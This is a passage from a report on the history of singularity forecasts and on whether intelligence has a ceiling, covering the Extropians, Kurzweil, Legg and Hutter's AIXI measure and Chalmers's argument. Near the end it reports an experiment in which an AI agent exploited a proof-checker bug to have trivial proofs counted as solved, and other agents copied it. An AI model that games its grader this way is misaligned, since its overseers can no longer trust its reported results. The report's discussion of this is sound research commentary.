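If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the machines' extra speed just keeps up, and growth is exponential. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows even though the machines keep getting faster. Neither man measured how much the work grows with each doubling, though economists have since measured it for several technologies.

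Solomonoff saw the weak point in assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for undiscovered technologies, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Yudkowsky later doubted that faster computers would speed up chip design much. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he considered how Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would change if Intel's engineers had much older or much newer computers. He guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to about 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, because computing speed was not what limited the engineers. Replacing the engineers with fast programs would be a bigger change than giving them better tools, but a program that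 thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993. A weakly superhuman mind works like a human mind but faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is also qualitatively better. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight.

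Solomonoff's model and Yudkowsky's series are both about the amount or speed of thinking, so they need only weak superhumanity. The physical limits leave ample room for that. A program that could think as well as a good scientist, but a million times faster, would do a 40-year career's worth of thinking in about 20 minutes.

Strong superhumanity also requires that there be ideas no person could reach in any amount of time. The example of the dog makes this easy to imagine, but it may not carry over to people. Unlike a dog, a person with enough time and paper can follow any written procedure, including the program of a superintelligence. But that person might follow the program correctly for a billion years and never understand the result.

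Vinge thought that the competitive advantage of more intelligent machines was so great that laws against them would only ensure that someone else got them first. But he also described how the singularity might not happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that hardware equal to the brain was 10 to 40 years away. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people believed, which might put computers as much as ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to continue it.

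### The Extropians and their wording

The Extropians were the group most often associated with the idea of life without limits. These transhumanists came together in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More, who wrote their statement of principles and revised it several times.

The first principle in *The Extropian Principles*, version 2.6 (More, 1996), is "Boundless Expansion", which calls for more intelligence, "an unlimited lifespan" and an advance into the universe "without end". The document also describes future posthumans as potentially immortal. It says that accelerating development is leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a Singularity, so it does not commit every Extropian to expecting one.

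That August, More and other members of the group's mailing list discussed what to call the first principle in the next version. Eric Watt Forste disliked "boundless" because people kept confusing the principle with "boundless optimism". He suggested "unlimited progress", which he thought was frank and closer to the movement's classical-liberal roots. Another member had proposed "limitless improvement", partly because its initials helped the list of principles spell "libido". In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) preferred "limitless" to "boundless" and "improvement" to "progress". He rejected "evolution" because biologists use the word without implying that anything gets better.

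He and Forste were choosing a slogan, and they worried about how outsiders would hear it. Nobody in his message asks whether improvement really has a limit.

In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) settled on "Perpetual Progress". He changed the "unlimited lifespan" to an "indefinite" one, and in version 3.11, from 2003, to an "open-ended" one. He kept the passage on accelerating development almost word for word but removed the clause about a Singularity. He also dropped a line about mastering reality "up to and beyond any currently foreseeable limits".

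The new wording is weaker than the old. Progress can be "perpetual" without being "boundless", because it can continue forever below a ceiling. Similarly, an open-ended lifespan has no fixed end but may still end, unlike an unlimited one. The change was incomplete, since version 3.0 still includes the phrase "advancing without end".

All the versions mainly express the value that people ought to overcome the limits on their intelligence and their lives. More called the 1996 version a codification of values, and he wrote in 1998 that the document deliberately did not specify particular beliefs or conclusions. The no-limits hypothesis is a factual claim that intelligence has no ceiling, and it neither implies that value nor follows from it. A doctor can want to end all disease without believing that medicine will ever do so, and someone who is sure that intelligence has no ceiling might want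 nobody to become more intelligent.

The 1996 and 1998 versions both include the line "No mysteries are sacrosanct, no limits unquestionable". Strictly, this means only that people may question any limit, though it is easy to read as the factual claim that there are none. The speed of light, for example, is still a limit even though physicists have questioned it for more than a century.

### Kurzweil's exponential

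Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his reading machines for blind people, brought the singularity to a much wider public. He argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. In his account, each technology improves quickly and then slows as it nears its limits, but a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so overall progress stays exponential.

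In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil complained that most forecasters extend recent progress in a straight line. He estimated that the 21st century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because he believed that the rate doubles every decade. If the century's ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate, they add up to 20,460 years.

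Exponential growth cannot produce a strict singularity, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he picked 2045, when he expected newly built machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He also expected people to merge with the machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claims that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

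The choice of a billion is arbitrary. A threshold of a million would be reached about ten doublings earlier, or in 2035 at one doubling a year, and the curve has no feature that distinguishes either date. Fitting the whole billionfold gain between 2029 and 2045 would require a doubling roughly every six and a half months.

Kurzweil accepted that physics limits computation, and he used Lloyd's ultimate laptop to estimate how far away the limits were. He thought that a one-kilogram computer could in practice reach about 10^42 calculations a second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power by around 2080. On those figures, growth would not reach the limit until decades after the singularity. He expected intelligence to keep growing after that by spreading through the universe, and he speculated about ways around the speed of light.

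In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post, the theorist Scott Aaronson credited Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential eventually bends, but wrote that Kurzweil expected current trends to continue "pretty much unabated" until they hit physical limits. Aaronson was less hopeful because he thought human stupidity and greed could easily wreck civilisation first.

In this report's terms, Kurzweil held the weak form of the hypothesis and did not need the strong one. His weakest assumption, which Solomonoff called a faith, is that a new technology will always be ready when the old one reaches its limits. His law is also mostly about computing power, and how much intelligence that adds depends on the task.

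### From the village idiot to Einstein

By 2008 Yudkowsky had stopped relying on hardware trends. He wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, and that technology would soon break the "upper bound" that human minds had set on intelligence for tens of thousands of years. This upper bound is only the highest level that anything on Earth has reached, so it does not show where the limit is.

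In two works from 2008, the blog post *My Childhood Role Model* and a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he explained why he expected the record to fall by a wide margin. He argued that people usually compare themselves only with other people, so they put the village idiot at the bottom of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the top. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. Their brains have the same parts, and both are far more intelligent than any chimpanzee.

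Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from this picture. The first is that if the whole human range is a small interval on a long scale, it would be a strange coincidence for the scale to end just above Einstein. Evolution produced human brains under tight limits on energy, skull size and time, and it stopped at the first design that could build a civilisation rather than the best possible one.

He also concluded that an AI might spend years below the level of the village idiot, where nobody would find it impressive, and then pass Einstein very soon afterwards. This would look like a sudden jump to human observers, even if the AI had been improving steadily.

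The drawing is a useful correction, but it has no units. We cannot use the distance from a mouse to a person to work out how much of the scale is left above the person. The argument from evolution is stronger because it gives a reason to think that brains are not the best possible design, but it does not show how much better the best design would be.

The claim about speed also depends on the task. Chess programs took 30 years to pass through the range of human skill. One first played in human tournaments in 1967, at the level of a weak club player, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

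### Disagreement among the transhumanists

Some of the most careful work on limits came from transhumanists themselves. In 1999 Anders Sandberg, then a leading figure in the Swedish movement, published a study of how energy, heat, density and signal delays would constrain "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers as large as planets. Light takes almost half a second to cross a planet the size of Jupiter, so a mind that large would be slow to reach a common decision, but a more compact one would be harder to cool.

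Sandberg shared the Extropian enthusiasm for expansion but still thought it worth finding out where expansion would stop. His giant minds were far beyond human scale, so his calculations supported the weak form of the hypothesis but counted against the strong one.

In a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's essay, Max More argued that superintelligent machines would still have to work through an economy full of slower people and institutions. He expected change to be fast but saw no reason to expect a sudden singularity. His objection is about speed, so it would apply however high the limit on intelligence was.

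Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed about what would drive the change. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would need new insight and not just the faster hardware that Moore's law predicted. It also said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen. If it was right about software, then extrapolating computing power, as Kurzweil did and Yudkowsky had done in 1996, cannot provide a date.

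In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky returned to the question of how much improvement a given amount of thinking produces. He still called it an open problem, almost 50 years after Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Even Vinge explored the alternative, in a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

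### The comparison with religion

Critics have often said that belief in the singularity is religious in form. Like some religions, it promises a coming transformation of the world, minds far greater than ours and an escape from death. The novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and in 2008 the science journalist John Horgan wrote that it was a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

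The Extropians had already argued about this among themselves. In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky had described future "Powers" beyond human comprehension. That November a pseudonymous member of the mailing list, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), replied in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* that such minds were possible, but that he or she had seen nothing to make belief in them "anything more than religious faith". Twirlip was objecting to the idea of thoughts that people are intrinsically unable to understand, which is the most extreme form of Vinge's strong superhumanity.

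*Re: Singularity-worship*, a reply from December apparently written by Yudkowsky, defended the possibility of new kinds of understanding, but conceded "an unjustified but probable faith" that the Powers would find even better ones. Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) distanced himself from "Singularity-worship" and presented his views on life after the singularity as educated guesses.

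More answered the charge by saying that faith and transhumanism are opposites. In the 1998 principles he defined faith in a better future as confidence that an external force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve people's problems. He argued that this kind of faith makes people passive, while extropians were supposed to solve the problems themselves and revise their views when evidence or criticism required it.

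This is a good defence of More's philosophy, which centred on human effort, but it works less well for the singularity. Someone who waits for a superintelligence to cure ageing and end poverty relies on an external force and so has faith by More's definition. This may be one reason the Singularity clause fitted awkwardly into a document about self-reliance, though More does not explain its removal in the text.

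The comparison is a reason to check the arguments more carefully, because people who badly want a conclusion tend to accept weak arguments for it. It cannot settle whether the belief is true. People have hoped to fly for as long as they have hoped to live forever, and flight turned out to be practical. Many of these forecasts came with dates, unlike most religious prophecies.

### The dates, as of December 2026

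| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | AI scientists far outgrow the human community | About 2036 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Did not happen |
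| Kurzweil | 2005 | AI that matches people at everything | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Billionfold gain in intelligence | 2045 | Open |

Good's date was wrong by at least 25 years, and some of his hardware forecasts were also wrong. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed only in 2000. His description of the machine was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that did many things in parallel, was fluent in ordinary language and learned partly through positive and negative reinforcement, all of which is true of the leading AI systems of 2026.

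Solomonoff's price forecast was also close. He expected hardware equal to a brain to cost about $10,000 in 2025. By then a leading AI chip cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and could do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, which is at the low end of the usual estimates for the brain.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous 30 years predicting it within 30 years. The period Vinge gave has not ended, and after the mathematical results of autumn 2026 it looks far more reasonable than it did a decade ago. But Good's standard was a machine that far surpasses people at *all* intellectual work, and no publicly known system has met it.

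Kurzweil's record is harder to judge because the result depends on who scores it. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but that some independent estimates were much lower. His forecast for 2029 will be easier to check if people can agree on what counts as everything a human can do.

Solomonoff, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil based their dates on trends in computing hardware and an estimate of what the brain does, and Good based his on a general judgement about how fast computers and research funding would grow. An error in the estimate for the brain can move such a date by decades. Solomonoff admitted that he might have underestimated the cost of a human-equivalent machine by a factor of three to ten, which by itself would delay his result by 6 to 13 years, though he thought another error might cancel it. None of the dates followed from the no-limits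 hypothesis, since assuming a higher limit on intelligence, or none, would not have changed the calculations. Nor is the failure of Good's and Yudkowsky's predictions evidence that the limit is low.

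## Measuring intelligence on a scale with a top, from 2007

The forecasters from Good to Kurzweil mostly measured computing power and assumed that intelligence would rise with it. Legg and Hutter tried to measure intelligence itself. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula that assigns every possible agent a score. The scores have a maximum, which seems to refute the strong form of the hypothesis, though how much it refutes depends on where the maximum comes from.

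### The formula, term by term

The formula treats all intelligent behaviour as an exchange of signals. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the agent is doing, so every environment has a built-in goal.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent player will notice and start guessing two.

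An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ))·V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the score. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

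There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They pointed out that IQ tests already reward this preference. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58.

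A toy version with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Weight | An ordinary agent's success | The best possible agent's success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1/2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Medium | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5875 | 0.825 |

If the ordinary agent became six times as successful in the complex environment, its score would rise by 0.0625, hardly more than the 0.05 it would gain by playing perfectly in the simple one. In the full formula, complex environments have far smaller weights. An environment that takes 40 bits to describe has a weight of less than a trillionth, and a program describing a hospital or a stock market would be much longer than 40 bits.

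This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a trivial program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. That program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

No one can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) compared some simple artificial agents using a prototype test that approximates the measure. The formula is mainly useful for reasoning about what intelligence could be like at the extreme.

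### Why there is a best possible agent

The weights add up to at most 1, and an agent's success in any environment is also at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. There is also a best agent, though the bound alone does not prove this, since scores could approach a limit that no agent reaches. The proof comes from treating the whole sum as a single lottery, in which an environment is drawn at random, with simple ones more likely, and the agent is not told which one. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in this lottery, and the lottery has a best strategy.

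AIXI is the agent that follows this strategy. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and uses each one's weight as its probability. After every signal, it drops the hypotheses that the signal contradicts and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Even AIXI does not succeed everywhere. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?". Each "Yes" wins the note, so an intelligent player soon says "Yes" every time. On the thirteenth "Yes" the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive. AIXI would probably be shot, because it does what is best on average given what it knows.

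The maximum score is below 1 for the same reason. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the computable environments include a heaven, which gives full reward whatever the agent does, and a hell, which gives none. Both count towards every agent's score, so no agent can score 0 or 1.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines may face a lower maximum. Legg and Hutter left this question open in 2007, but added that if such a limit existed and people exceeded it, human thought would have to contain something no computer could reproduce. Leike and Hutter later proved that computable agents can come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score on a version of the measure that gives less weight to distant rewards. Their proof uses a table of what AIXI would do in every situation during its first k steps. If k is large enough, later rewards hardly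 affect the score.

So on this measure, for every computable agent there is a better one, but they all score below a fixed limit. Improvement never has to end, but the strong form of the hypothesis is still false.

The table is also far from practical. If the environment can send ten different signals at each step, a table that covers every sequence of 68 signals needs 10^68 entries, more than the number of bits a one-litre sphere can hold before it collapses into a black hole. A clever program could do much better than a table, but Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence. The ceiling for machines that people could build is therefore probably well below AIXI, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

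AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world, which a machine that redesigns itself has to do, and it cannot reason properly about another AIXI. Both problems arise because its hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses both.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the choice of scale

In his 2012 paper, Hutter asked what a maximum would mean for an intelligence explosion. He began with an imaginary world where the only activity is tic-tac-toe. The game has strategies that never lose, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Computers in this world could become a billion times faster without becoming more intelligent, because intelligence there consists only of playing tic-tac-toe well.

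Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No existing computer can do this, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

He then showed how a change of scale can turn this slow approach into a singularity. Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence 1, and engineers have a program of intelligence t at time t. They reach perfection at time 1 without an explosion. But if they measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is intelligence on the first scale, the same programs playing the same games score 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and the score becomes infinite at time 1.

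Hutter thought the original scale was more natural, because a program at 0.999 seems only slightly less intelligent than a perfect one. That is reasonable for a single game but can be wrong for long projects. Suppose *I* is the chance that an agent gets one step of a project right, and that any mistake ruins the whole project.

| Chance of getting a step right | 1/(1 − I) | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
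| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point on the original scale. It makes little difference to a ten-step project, but it takes a thousand-step project from near-certain failure to a fair chance of success. The second scale gives a better idea of how long a project the agent can complete, though neither is the true scale of intelligence.

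Hutter similarly argued that in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, just as a split second can decide a race. A maximum score therefore does not imply that the consequences of greater intelligence are limited.

However, changing the scale doesn't change which agent is best. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is unbeatable whether its score is 1 or infinity. People who say that intelligence is unlimited may mean that the scale has no top or that every possible agent has a superior, but only the second claim is about the agents themselves.

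Even the second claim depends on how the environments give rewards. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward at 1 so that they could compare environments without choosing how much to discount future rewards. Without a cap, an environment could give an agent as many points as whatever whole number the agent chose. Another agent could always choose a higher number, so there would be no best agent. It would be odd to call this unlimited intelligence, since choosing a larger number takes no insight.

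### Speed and intelligence

Most of the early arguments for a singularity were about speed, and Hutter asked whether speed would make anyone more intelligent. If a computer simulates a whole society and engineers double the computer's speed, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the computer's speed went to infinity in finite time, they would live through an endless future while the outside world seemed to stop, but they would not necessarily be more intelligent than before.

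If the agent alone speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from the same information. If the environment alone speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

Engineers could also use the extra computing for more inhabitants instead of faster ones. Hutter expected a larger society to invent more, but he doubted that it would necessarily be more intelligent as a whole. Although ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, he saw no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

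Universal intelligence measures time in rounds of interaction. An agent scores higher if it learns from fewer observations, but an agent that takes a year over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out on purpose, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

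This is a sensible choice for a definition, but it leaves out much of what makes machines powerful. A program that equalled a good scientist but ran a million times as fast would score no higher than the scientist. People could therefore be near the top of the scale, and machines might still transform society just by thinking faster.

Outsiders might struggle to tell the two kinds of progress apart. Hutter pointed out that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it, so an advanced society of programs that compressed its messages might look like noise from outside. But if intelligence had a ceiling not far above human level, which he thought unlikely, outsiders could record what the programs did and follow it in slow motion.

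### Where people stand

Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments. They were less sure about complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score almost as high as people.

Hutter could not rule out that people are near the maximum, partly because behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once observers identify the person's real goal. But he also observed that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he saw no good argument that the series should end near humans. Like Yudkowsky's scale from the village idiot to Einstein, this comparison makes it plausible that intelligence can exceed the human level, but does not show by how much.

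Even a numerical answer might not be very informative. In the toy example, an agent that was perfect in the first two environments and useless in the third would score 0.75, or 91% of the maximum. It would look almost optimal despite solving none of the complex problems. Likewise, a person could score close to AIXI, yet an agent that scored slightly higher than the person could be able to cure diseases that no person can.

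### How much the reference machine matters

The most serious technical objection concerns the reference machine. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A program can translate between any two machines, so switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by no more than a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. But those bits are in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

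Leike and Hutter showed that someone could build a reference machine that puts almost all the weight on one world. That world works normally as long as the agent follows a certain rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI built with this machine would nearly always obey the rule, however foolish, because it would expect to lose all future reward by breaking it. Its score on an ordinary reference machine could be close to the lowest possible. A scale built with the rigged machine could also give almost the maximum score to an agent that does nothing.

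The weighting can even leave the middle of the scale empty. If 99.9% of the weight falls on a world where one first move leads to heaven and any other leads to hell, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Requiring the reference machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because one would still have to choose the standard. A 2010 attempt to find the most natural machines by averaging over how easily they simulate one another failed because the average does not exist.

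The objection doesn't affect whether a ceiling exists, because every reference machine gives a scale with a maximum. But the choice of machine does affect which agents come close to that maximum, and so how far below it people are.

Other critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but not using Occam's razor to weight those environments. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the data cannot show that the simpler one is true. Preferring it is an assumption about the world, and agents would rank differently under another assumption.

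### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Kevin Kelly argued in his 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine simply smarter than a person. The formula has the same problem, because it has to add different abilities together. In the toy example, an agent that scores 1, 0.2 and 0.2 and an agent that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 both total 0.575. The first is better in the simple environment, and the second is four times as successful in the medium one. Genewein and colleagues accept that agents with similar scores below the maximum can have very different abilities.

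People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise the results in one number. Machines need not follow this pattern. Legg and Hutter described a program with separate tricks for each type of IQ question, which could get a respectable IQ but be almost useless at anything else.

Without weights, one agent could be ranked as more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. For any agent, however stupid, there is an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes all others. Ranking agents across all environments therefore requires deciding which environments matter more.

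This result does not rule out superintelligence. The environments in the proof exist only to reward one agent's habits, and nobody needs a machine that does well in them. People care about a large but limited range of work, such as proving theorems, designing drugs and running companies. A machine could be better than every person at nearly all of this work, which would make it superintelligent on any sensible weighting of tasks. Kelly's objection is stronger against claims that a machine is exactly ten or a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

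### Scales without a top

Some formal models of the mind have no highest level. Ordinary computers are at the bottom, since they cannot answer Turing's question about which programs stop. A hypercomputer that could answer it for ordinary computers would be on the second level, a machine that could answer it for those hypercomputers would be on the third, and so on forever. Machines on each level can solve strictly more problems than those on the level below.

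If people were already above ordinary computers in this hierarchy, the strong form of the hypothesis would be true and computers would still never become superintelligent. More speed and memory let a computer solve larger problems of the kinds it can already solve, but never raise it to the next level. But the evidence that people are above the lowest level is poor. Legg and Hutter note that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics, and no experiment has shown a need for a law that it couldn't simulate. If the brain obeys the standard laws, people and computers are on the same level.

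Models like these also raise a doubt about measuring intelligence with ordinary numbers. A score that keeps rising by at least one point at a time eventually passes any given number, but a machine could keep improving without end and never reach some other possible machine. Similarly, a mathematician who keeps adding Gödel's unprovable statements as axioms can always prove more, but after any finite number of additions can still prove less than someone who has all of them at once.

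### How Google DeepMind uses the scale

Whether intelligence is unlimited therefore depends partly on the scale. It is more useful to ask what a further gain in intelligence would let an agent do. Genewein and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2026 report for Google DeepMind, whose 14 authors include Legg and Hutter.

They use universal intelligence loosely, as a scale with AIXI at the top, and do not score any point on it. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) where a system roughly matches the median person on most intellectual tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it perhaps ten times as fast. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence first.

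They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Programs can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in memory, make exact copies of themselves and share what they learn directly. These advantages grow with computing power, while the human brain stays much the same.

Their table of fundamental limits has six entries. Three are the limits of physics, of computational complexity and of logic. The other three have more to do with acting in the world:

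- Some experiments have to run in real time, because no simulation of a living body or an economy is accurate enough.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to build.
- Measurements are never perfectly precise or complete, which limits how well any agent can predict or control events.

None of these six limits shows whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. The strict limits usually apply only to perfect solutions, and Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems we may be unable to know how good an approximation can be until we find it and run it.

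The report describes four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen together.

| Pathway | What would happen | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | Developers use more computing, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase in scale adds |
| New methods | Researchers replace or greatly change today's way of building AI | Nobody can predict such discoveries |
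| Groups | Many AGI-level systems divide up the work | Which tasks groups do better, and how to organise them |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems do the research that produces better AI | Whether progress explodes, fades out or does something in between |

The third pathway does not require any single system to exceed the human level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, ten billion copies of a system could run for every one that can run today. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster AGI systems would not add up to a superintelligence. Hutter's doubts from 2012 still apply to tasks that are hard to divide, and the report leaves open which tasks those are.

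It also lists seven possible bottlenecks. AI companies could run out of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Today's neural networks might prove inadequate, research might keep getting harder, and governments or the public might deliberately slow development. All of these concern how far and how fast engineers can improve AI, and none of them sets a limit on intelligence itself.

The sixth bottleneck, the "abstraction barrier", comes closest to a ceiling near the human level. The idea is that a system trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw experience. The authors imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity.

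That is probably right, but no person alive before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of further experiments and mathematics, so the example may show only that new concepts require new data. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which relied on a kind of code new to specialists, suggests that the barrier is weak in mathematics. It could be stronger in sciences where testing a new concept requires slow physical experiments.

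Measurement is the last bottleneck, because AI developers improve their systems by testing them. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how to design a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. People cannot easily grade work they could not do themselves, and automatic graders have flaws that a capable system can exploit.

In one experiment they describe, researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one and still have the original counted as solved. Others soon copied the trick. Some of the agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

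## The philosophers' dispute over the inference, 2010 to 2017

Legg and Hutter's scale has a maximum, but that does not settle whether machines will ever get near it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Over the next seven years critics disputed most of the premises. Some denied that intelligence can grow without limit, while others accepted that it can but denied that a singularity follows.

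### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
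4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so a person could accept every premise and still expect no singularity this century. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

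Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Intelligence might arise on very few planets, and anyone who wonders how it arose must come from one of them. Chalmers then relied mainly on the argument from copying the brain.

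The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems, as programmers usually can with a working program or training method. He observed that human reproduction and brain copying are not extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He thought that copied brains on fast hardware would still help researchers find an extendible method.

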